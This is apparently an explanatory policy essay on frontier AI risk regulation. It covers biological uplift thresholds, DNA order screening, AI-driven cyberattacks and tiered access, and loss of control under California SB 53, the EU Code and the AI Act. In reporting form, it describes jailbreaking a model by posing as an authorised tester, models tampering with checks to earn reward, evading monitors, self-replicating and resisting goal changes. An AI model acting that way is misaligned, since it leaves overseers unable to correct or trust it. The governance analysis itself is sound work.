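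In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out meaningful uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks.) The 2026 cards are more worrying. Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time, according to the notes. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated both as CB-1 models and judged that they had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way. It was less worried about the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, which it judged, with some uncertainty, to offer only limited help to people who otherwise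 lack the ability. It went back to the CB-1 classification for the newer Sonnet 5.5, according to the Anthropic Transparency Hub.

These findings seem to conflict with the laboratory trial, whose participants were close to the people in the CB-1 definition. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The difference is partly because the models are about a year newer, and partly because a cautious company may treat a model as CB-1 without having seen a novice succeed with it. According to *Section 2* of the same third-party notes, Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, so the company had to rely on judgement. A CB level also describes an ability, not the probability of an attack, and this distinction affects what any obligation can be shown to achieve.

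The CB-2 threshold has also changed. It used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy requires that the model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks more like a higher threshold, because a model can help a good team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. The description of Mythos 5 fits that case. A company that rewrites a threshold in its framework also changes its legal obligations to California.

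Outsiders can check little of this. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the CB-2 conclusion depends largely on evaluations that need a lot of human work, and that the newest automated test dated from May 2026.

### A calculation with invented numbers

How much would an uplift of 1.4 matter? Take four quantities: the number of attempts a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI (p), the factor by which AI multiplies that chance (u), and the share of attempts that safeguards cut off from the model's help (s). People who are cut off go back to search engines and textbooks, with their old chance of success. Then:

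extra successful attacks a year = N × p × (1 − s) × (u − 1)

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of succeeding without AI, so that one attack succeeds every ten years on average. Suppose also that safeguards cut off 80% of the attempts. These three numbers are invented, and only the uplift factors come from the trial.

| Uplift factor | Where it comes from | Extra attacks a year, no safeguards | Extra attacks a year, 80% cut off |
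|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Bottom of the interval | −0.026 | −0.005 |
| 1.42 | Central estimate | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| 2.62 | Top of the interval | 0.162 | 0.032 |

At the top of the interval, AI without safeguards adds one attack about every six years, which more than doubles the original rate. With safeguards, it adds one every 31 years. At the central estimate, it adds one every 24 years without safeguards and one every 119 years with them. At the bottom of the interval, the model's answers mislead attackers, so safeguards do slight harm by sending them back to better sources.

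The trial is compatible with a large increase in risk and with none. A regulator has more reason to attend to the higher estimate, because if the uplift is 2.62 and there are no safeguards, there will be additional biological attacks. If it is 0.74, unnecessary safeguards would waste some money and inconvenience some biologists.

The calculation treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a helpful model might persuade more people that the project is worth trying. The trial could not measure this effect, because no experiment with law-abiding volunteers can show how many people would be tempted. With 20 attempts instead of 10 and the central uplift of 1.42, there would be 0.184 extra attacks a year without safeguards, more than at the top of the interval with 10 attempts.

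An attack takes several tasks in a row, so the factor might also compound. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a combined factor of 2.9. The trial does not support this, since its estimate for finishing all three core tasks was only 1.32, though that interval is also wide (0.69 to 2.35).

For capable groups, a factor by which the chance of success rises is the wrong measure of a model's help. If a team already has an even chance of success, a model can at most double it. But the model could also change how many people the weapon kills, which the formula doesn't include.

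### What a developer can do

The Code first requires signatories to test their models with at least as much skill at getting the most out of them as the relevant misusers would have. This is a sensible rule, because results depend on who uses the model. In the laboratory trial, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to look at, and a tester who copied them would underestimate what a more practised user could get. Testing how much a model would help trained biologists likewise requires trained biologists. The Code includes human uplift studies among its examples of suitable methods, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The laboratory trial took about twice that, and two newer models came out while it was running. A developer that wants results before release will therefore rely on written tests, which seem to exaggerate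 what novices can do in the laboratory.

An evaluation alone doesn't stop anyone. The Code lists the measures that do mostly as examples, and signatories choose whichever are appropriate. Refusal training and filters are both meant to keep a novice from getting the missing knowledge, and the Code requires them to withstand attempts to get round them. Safeguards performed poorly in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite them. If safeguards stop 10% of attempts instead of 80%, the central estimate in the table rises to 0.038 extra attacks a year, nearly as high as with no safeguards. Newer filters may do much better, but stricter ones also block more legitimate research, because it often involves the same analysis as weapons work.

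Vetted access means giving the most capable version only to users whom the developer has checked. This probably stops novices better than a filter does, since a person with no institution behind him never gets access to that version. It is much weaker against the kind of user in Anthropic's five cases, because a working scientist may pass any check of identity and employer. Developers therefore also have to monitor what vetted users do with the model.

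A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This has a great advantage, since users have no filter to bypass. The Code mentions filtering training data, but its example concerns undesirable behaviour, and it does not specifically call for removing biological knowledge. Removal can also exclude useful material, such as papers on how a virus spreads, which help vaccine researchers. One of the Code's recitals calls for measures that do not unduly reduce a model's value to medicine.

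Weight security matters against attackers who could steal the model, which in practice means a state or a very capable criminal group. It is the obligation best suited to states, but its minimum level is set for criminals, so the match is looser than it seems. Signatories must plan for insiders, non-state outsiders (the EUR 1 million team described earlier) and "other expected threat actors". A foreign intelligence service can spend far more than that team, but signatories have to plan for one only if they expect it to be a threat.

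### Open weights and the exemption

Publishing a model's weights defeats most of these measures, since users can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing. Removing dangerous information from the training data holds up best, but someone who has that information and some skill can train the model on it. Evaluation is still useful before release, when the developer can decide not to publish the weights, but afterwards it can only inform people of the risk.

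Marginal risk also explains why the Code lifts the security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of one that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model when he can download a better one, so the money spent guarding it would do more good elsewhere. How soon a closed model qualifies for this exemption depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

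The reasoning is sound if "inferior" means less capable in the dangerous domain, but the Code refers only to the model's capabilities, without specifying which ones. An open model could be better overall than a closed one but know much less about the sensitive biology, because its developer removed most of that material from the training data. Read literally, the exemption might then cover the closed model, although stealing it would give an attacker capabilities he couldn't download. The Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, so the European AI Office could require a separate comparison for each risk. The exemption also doesn't change the safety commitment, so a developer that no longer has to protect the weights must still maintain whatever filters and refusals the risk requires.

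These rules do not cover specialised biology models, and would not cover the drug-design system described earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August 2026 that genome models had designed 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Such models can be quite small.

### Screening DNA orders

Somebody who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from companies that make it. If those companies check every order and customer, it doesn't matter whether the buyer got instructions from a filtered chatbot, a downloaded model or a library. The duty to screen falls on the supplier and applies before any harm is done, when the buyer is acquiring materials, a step that AI developers hardly control.

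American companies used to screen synthetic DNA orders voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the move towards binding rules and notes similar initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a national policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers and screen orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of an article in Science, reports that the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

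The largest gap is that the policy covers only people who receive federal research funding, which a terrorist is unlikely to have. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will extend the checks to everyone, which is plausible if running two systems costs more than running one. Congress could require them to, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that the text for such a law already exists. Esvelt also points out that the policy exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the letters of the genetic code), and that a buyer might divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories.

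DNA screening is becoming harder. Checks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones can miss a new design with the same effect, and AI makes new designs easier. A federal standard was due to switch from checking resemblance to checking function on 13 October. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). 王 reports that the new policy gives most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology without enough funding.

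Even complete screening would not address every threat. A state can make its own DNA, and a trained scientist at a respectable institute looks like any other customer. Chemical weapons and naturally occurring toxins require no DNA. One such toxin is ricin, which featured in an alleged plot that Indian police investigated in 2025. The suspects had consulted chatbots, though Digi24 notes that it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too. Governments are responsible for those measures, and obligations on AI developers cannot replace them.

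## Help with cyberattacks

Every step of a cyberattack happens on computers, with no need for a laboratory or materials, so a model can do much of the work as well as explain it. Researchers can also study this threat more easily than biological weapons, because they can let a model attack a simulated company and watch how far it gets.

### From a weakness to damage

The attacker first looks for a weakness, such as a programming error or an easily guessed password. To use a programming error, he needs an exploit, which is code that turns the error into a way in. He enters, often through an unimportant machine, and spreads to other machines and more powerful accounts until he reaches what he wants. Then he does damage, perhaps by copying secrets or locking files and demanding a ransom.

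A model can help with all five steps. AI is highly likely to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but unlikely to change what they want, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Defenders can also act at every step. An update removes the error, internal barriers slow the spread, a security team may notice the intruder, and backups limit the damage. These measures help whether the attacker used the newest model, an old one or none at all.

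### Why a rule made for weapons fits badly

Searching a network for flaws is the first step in both attacking it and repairing it. Everyone who runs a network therefore needs someone to do this, whereas very few people need to know how to make a nerve agent. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used several recent models to search its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. A rule that removed this skill from models would also take it away from defenders.

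Cyberattacks are also common, and most are small. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 of those cases and considered 80 (about 4%) nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Developers can therefore use real attacks to learn which safeguards work, but they can hardly do this with biological weapons. They can also accept a safeguard that stops most but not all attackers, since a single failure rarely causes a disaster.

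Victims can often repair the damage. An organisation with good backups can restore its files, and a single patch protects everyone who installs it. But nobody can take back stolen secrets, or revive a patient who died while a hospital's systems were down. Recovery can also be slow. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered attack. Still, preparing to recover is a defence that works even against attackers whom no safeguard on a model would stop.

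### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model attacks by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model had done so before April 2026.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
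| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks were small and undefended, and the models started with a foothold inside, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Zero Energy is much harder, with stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers for the models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first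 try.

The median run took that model 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The article cautions that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main Windows protections, that the software lacked the latest patches, and that nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords.

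Other limits of the test may instead have led it to understate what the models can do. Better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes an AISI statement that describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the central question for this threat model. A skilled attacker could let the model work and step in when it got stuck, so he should do at least as well as the model alone. But the model could add little for an expert who would have got in anyway, and a great deal for someone who could never have started without it. No experiment on Zero Energy compares how much the model helps these two kinds of attacker.

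### Attacks on real organisations

In 2025 Anthropic exposed what it called the first "AI-orchestrated" cyber espionage campaign, which Just Security attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By the company's account, people chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while Claude did most of the work in between. The hackers got past its refusals partly by posing as a security firm carrying out authorised tests. Any filter would struggle to catch this, because an honest tester and a spy can make the same request.

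More recent attacks needed less skill. Since September 2026 the NCSC has recorded several break-ins with autonomous penetration-testing tools, which defenders use to search their own networks for weaknesses. The attackers found old flaws much faster, sometimes by trying long lists of weak passwords, but did not exploit any new ones, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Some of the tools are free to download. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

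The most impressive attacks have happened in tests with the safeguards off, while many real attacks have used ordinary tools against badly protected systems. The NCSC expects the threat to get worse, and in *Cyber chief* (2026) it warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

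In the tests OpenAI cited as evidence, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that experts had hardened against attack, and turned them into working exploits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test by an outside security company that worked with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI also thinks its Zero Energy results support the Critical designation, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

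Both conditions describe a model that works alone. A model that needed an expert to correct it twice a day might not qualify, even though it would be very useful to a criminal group with such an expert. OpenAI's safeguards address human misuse, but a developer that waits until a model reaches the Critical level to add them could act too late. OpenAI already treated earlier models as "High", one level below Critical, and had been strengthening their safeguards since February.

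If OpenAI's framework calls for a safeguard at the Critical level, omitting it could violate California law, though the company can rewrite the Critical threshold, as Anthropic rewrote CB-2.

### Refusing everyone, or checking who asks

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk probably excludes attacks that a person closely supervises, so the Code matters more here. The Code's examples of safeguards include access for vetted users.

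The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse all advanced cyber requests. This puts defenders at a disadvantage, since they usually obey the rules, while attackers can use other models. In July 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the defenders asked a commercial model for help and ran into its safety restrictions. They then used an open Chinese model, which worked, according to CEPA's *Cybersecurity*. The case is an argument against using the same guardrails for everybody, although the article concludes more broadly that guardrails hinder defence.

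Models also fail to refuse some attackers. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and one answer is not a whole attack, but it shows why developers also have to detect repeated attempts by the same person.

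OpenAI monitors for misuse across conversations and refuses more kinds of request from accounts it considers risky. This monitoring raises false alarms about defenders, because their work looks like an attack. OpenAI admits that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security. Some defenders also can't let an outside company see their data during an incident. They can avoid this by running an open model on their own machines, but it is usually weaker. When attackers buy access through illegal resellers, the developer sees the reseller's account and not the attacker using it.

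Tiered access gives the public a restricted model and vetted defenders a more permissive one. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders after many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It restricted Astra further, starting with a small group of testers. Tiered access fits the threat better than blanket refusal because it limits attackers' access while giving at least some defenders the capability they need.

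A small hospital with one technician is still likely to wait longer for access than a bank. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that restricted access also concentrates power over AI in a few companies. Vetting has to be quick and cheap to answer these complaints, but that makes it easier to fool.

Giving software makers early access avoids part of this problem, because their patches help customers who never use the model. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws across the major operating systems and browsers, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and Anthropic formed Project Glasswing, a coalition of technology and security firms, to address the risk. Fixing flaws takes a lot of work, because somebody has to check every report and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's free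 software may not have the time. Neither the Code nor the three state laws require early access, although the Code mentions giving other people tools to reduce the risk.

Weight security stops a thief from getting an unrestricted model before anyone else has one. It hardly hinders defenders, except those who want to run the best model on their own computers. Meeting the Code's minimum, protection against the EUR 1 million team, will require stronger security as models improve. If the team had a model without safeguards, EUR 1 million would pay for thousands of runs like the ones on Zero Energy. The team can't buy such a model from OpenAI, but it may be able to download one within a year or so.

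### How long restricted access lasts

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the best models of February, four months earlier. On simulated networks it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the networks. Overall, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By December the NCSC was using an estimate of 4 to 6 months.

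OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September 2026. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, a comparable one would appear between early January and early April 2027. The NCSC says only that one is likely during 2027, and this vaguer forecast may be more sensible. AISI warned that its July result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. The same lag would put open equivalents of April's leading models, including Mythos Preview, between August and November, but no published test seems to show one.

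The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model, in July. It was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not block any of the offensive work.

Defenders get only part of those months, because they can't start until they have access themselves. Then they have to find the flaws, write the patches and get everyone to install them. The durations in this table are invented.

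| | Slow installation | Fast installation |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders get access | 30 days | 30 days |
| They find and confirm the flaws | 30 days | 30 days |
| Software makers write and test patches | 30 days | 30 days |
| Organisations install the patches | 60 days | 7 days |
| Total | 150 days | 97 days |
| Time to spare with a 4-month lag (122 days) | −28 days | 25 days |
| Time to spare with a 7-month lag (213 days) | 63 days | 116 days |

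If installation is slow and the lag is short, attackers have an equally capable open model four weeks before the last patch is installed. If installation is fast, defenders finish patching before attackers have such a model, whether the lag is short or long. The developer controls only the first row, so even a perfectly run access programme can fail because of delays outside the developer's control.

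A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so from the day it comes out, anyone who hasn't installed it is in more danger, whatever happens with open models. This is one reason the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, not days. It also advises them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, watch constantly for intruders, keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack. They should replace old systems that can't be patched, or take them offline, which alone could take a factory or a water company much longer than seven months.

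The months of delay recur with each new generation of models. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If open models follow the same curve 4 to 7 months later, vetted defenders can always use a model that handles tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can. This lead helps only the defenders who have access to the closed model.

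### Where the defence belongs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most of the defence should happen downstream of the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, their main approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. One reason they give is that downstream defenders have context that a model lacks. An email provider, for example, can see that the same message went to 10,000 strangers. Another is that defenders can use AI to find flaws in a program before releasing it, when attackers can't yet reach it.

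The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* repeated the case for resilience in May 2026, after Mythos. It argues that keeping capable models away from attackers is brittle because it relies on "a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads the defences across society. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience now may later feel forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. Educated Guesswork reaches a similar view, arguing that guardrails on hosted models can't stop sophisticated users because they can switch to open ones.

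Their critics reply that attackers now move too fast for this. Lawfare notes that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The critics argue that a defence that depends on millions of separate organisations will always be slower than an attacker who needs only one of them to be late in fixing the flaw. *The dual-use gap* accepts that AI helps defenders but argues that the help is unlikely to reach all of them in time. On this view, limits on models are worthwhile even if they only delay attackers.

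The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Stricter limits on Astra would not have stopped criminals who used free tools and open models to guess weak passwords, but better passwords would have. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four well-known routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

The same attacks also show how poor resilience has been so far. The NCSC blames years of neglect, and its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, acknowledges that none of his advice is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations that ignored this advice for a decade may still not be following it by next spring.

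Zero Energy supports the critics' point about speed. The network was probably better protected than many real ones, and the models got in by routes its designers hadn't planted. But the network had no security team, which makes the result weaker evidence against resilience, since monitoring and recovery are a large part of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Haigh says the result does not show that a model could evade a capable team. AISI has said it will add active defences to its tests, and those results would be much better evidence of who is right.

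For now the two positions are less opposed than they sound. Restricted access is probably the main thing keeping criminals from using Astra's full abilities this winter, so it would be a mistake to drop it because it is temporary. But it does little good unless defenders use the time to improve their security, and most of that work needs money and staff that no AI developer controls. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) argues that only the government can build the long-term defence. Frontier AI laws could help by requiring developers to give the makers of widely used software early access to their most capable models, but they can't make hospitals replace old servers.

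## Loss of control

Loss of control, unlike a weapons plot or a ransomware attack, doesn't require a person who wants to do harm. Even when every customer is honest and the developer's staff are careful, a model can cause harm by doing something that nobody intended and that people can't stop in time.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that create or improve other models by themselves. SB 53's wording covers a model evading the control of its developer or user. The two usually coincide, but they could differ if a country's electricity companies relied on one model so heavily that switching it off would cut power to hospitals. In practice nobody could shut the model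 down, although it had evaded no one. The Code's definition could cover this case, but SB 53's probably could not.

### Three degrees

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades a loss of control by how bad it is, which neither text does. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive the people who test them, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 scenarios. It compared the scenarios on severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it begins), and arrived at three degrees of loss of control. The examples here are invented.

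- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to reach the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events. An agent might delete a company's test database, which an engineer restores by lunchtime.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost. A model might spread copies of itself over thousands of rented computers, and finding them all might take months.
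- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Apollo reserves it for human extinction.

The scale has a gap near the top. If a model gained lasting control of the world's governments and nobody died, the event would be too permanent to count as bounded loss of control but not deadly enough to count as strict loss of control. Apollo says its boundaries are approximate.

Apollo argues, rightly it seems, that each degree calls for different legal obligations. A company can handle deviations much as it handles other software faults, with logs and backups. A bounded loss calls for isolation, monitoring and an emergency plan. After a strict loss, nobody is left to enforce any obligation, so only preventive obligations are useful. SB 53's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage exclude nearly all deviations. The Code's definition has no such thresholds, although the risk must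 still be large enough to be systemic.

### From an unintended aim to lasting harm

The pathway usually begins with an aim that the developer did not intend. An "aim" here is a consistent direction in what the model does, whether or not the model can want things. Training can produce such an aim. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software scores the results. If the model earns points for passing checks, it may learn to tamper with them, which developers call reward hacking.

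The model must also be capable of acting on the aim and have access to something that matters, such as the internet, the company's code or a payment account. Finally, people must fail to notice what it is doing, or be unable to reverse it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure most of this pathway, though their formula has no separate factor for access. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, then multiplied the three scores together. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.16, and halving any one of them would halve it to 0.08. On this view, a safeguard can help by lowering any of the three.

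The researchers then put the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and an automatic monitor missed it. The overall scores predicted the models' average failure rates well, with a correlation of 0.84. That estimate is quite uncertain because it is based on only 13 models (a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95), and five of the 13 are from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. For individual scenarios the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

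GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure because the two differed in how well they got past monitoring. A rule based only on capability would treat them alike. The Code lets signatories leave propensities out of their risk tiers, so its minimum requirement is too narrow for this threat.

Loss of control doesn't strictly require an AI to have an unintended aim, and Apollo also includes plain malfunctions. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

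The threat comes from the model itself, so rules that screen out bad users do nothing about it. A reputable bank could pass every identity check and still be running the same dangerous model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help either if it acts dangerously without being asked. Closing the customer's account stops only one copy of the model, and only if someone notices the problem in time.

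Limits on access help when they apply to the model itself. Apollo Research recommends giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. An agent that drafts invoices needs to read the price list but not to send payments. However, the customer often grants these permissions, while the frontier laws bind the developer. When a developer uses its own model, it controls both the model's design and its permissions, so obligations on developers fit internal use unusually well.

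### Training and internal use

A model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its highest-risk work.

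California addresses internal use more explicitly than Europe does. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer's account of internal use to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer's framework must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The act doesn't define "extensively", so a developer could argue that a trial with 200 engineers doesn't qualify.

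The requirement that developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services has several weaknesses. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule instead of reporting every three months. It must summarise "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so the content depends on how much it chose to assess. The office has no express duty to review the summaries, as it does for incident reports, and the public has no right to see them. Three months is also a long interval. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. On a three-month schedule, California would have received about two summaries in that period.

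It is less clear how SB 53's framework requirements apply to training. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development, but its list of what a framework must describe refers to deployment and internal use. A model that operates real software during a training run is arguably in internal use, though the statute doesn't settle this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out the company's compliance with California and EU law, covers internal use narrowly. Its risk processes apply to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. SB 53 gives circumventing oversight as just one example of a risk from internal use.

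The Code's commitments start earlier. Signatories agree to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They run lighter tests at points they choose during development, for example after a certain amount of computing or when more staff get access, but they don't have to complete the full assessment until just before they place the model on the market. At about the same time, they must report to the European AI Office how the model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, though that use may already have gone on for months.

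### Does EU law bind before release?

The Code's legal force depends on when the European Union's AI Act applies. Under Recital 97, the obligations for general-purpose models apply once a provider has placed the model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this means supplying the model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) also excludes from the Act research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service.

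Whether the Act covers internal use matters less for a model that the company later sells. Pistillo separates this question from the duties that providers of covered models have before release, and those duties extend over the model's whole life. A provider that launches a model in December must therefore account for how it managed the risks in June, although in June it could have told the AI Office that no duty applied yet. According to an undated legal summary on Lexis+, the Commission recognises that some provider duties, including a duty to notify, relate to the development stage.

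It is harder to show that the Act covers a model the company never sells, but Pistillo argues that it does. The Act applies to providers who put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the Union. A model is of little use inside a company until engineers connect it to tools and an interface, which makes it part of a system. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, and the obligations for models apply.

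There are good objections to reading the EU AI Act as covering models used only internally. Article 2 refers to *placing* general-purpose models on the market and does not mention putting them into service. Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines likewise count a model as placed on the market if it is used in internal processes that are essential in this way. It is debatable whether a model that writes code for next year's product is "essential" to that product.

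Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a provider develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A company might claim this exemption for a model that automates AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, and compares it with EU chemicals law. That law treats small experiments under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year, differently from work to develop a product or scale up its production. A model that helps a company build its next commercial model looks more like product development. Pistillo still calls the whole question open.

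| Stage | California SB 53 | The Code | Does the AI Act make it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No report due; unclear whether the framework must cover it | Lighter tests, weight security, continue only if the risk is acceptable | Doubtful before any deployment |
| Internal use before a sale | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | As in training | Disputed at the time, but the provider must account for it at release |
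| Internal use with no sale | As before a sale | As in training | Disputed, and less likely if all the use is outside the EU |
| Release | Public report with each new model | Full assessment and report to the AI Office | Yes |

Because the EU rules refer to use "in the Union", a developer that decides a model is too dangerous to sell but keeps using it in San Francisco to design the next one probably has fewer European duties than if it had put the model on sale. California's law applies to that developer, but mainly requires it to describe what it is doing.

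### What a passed test proves

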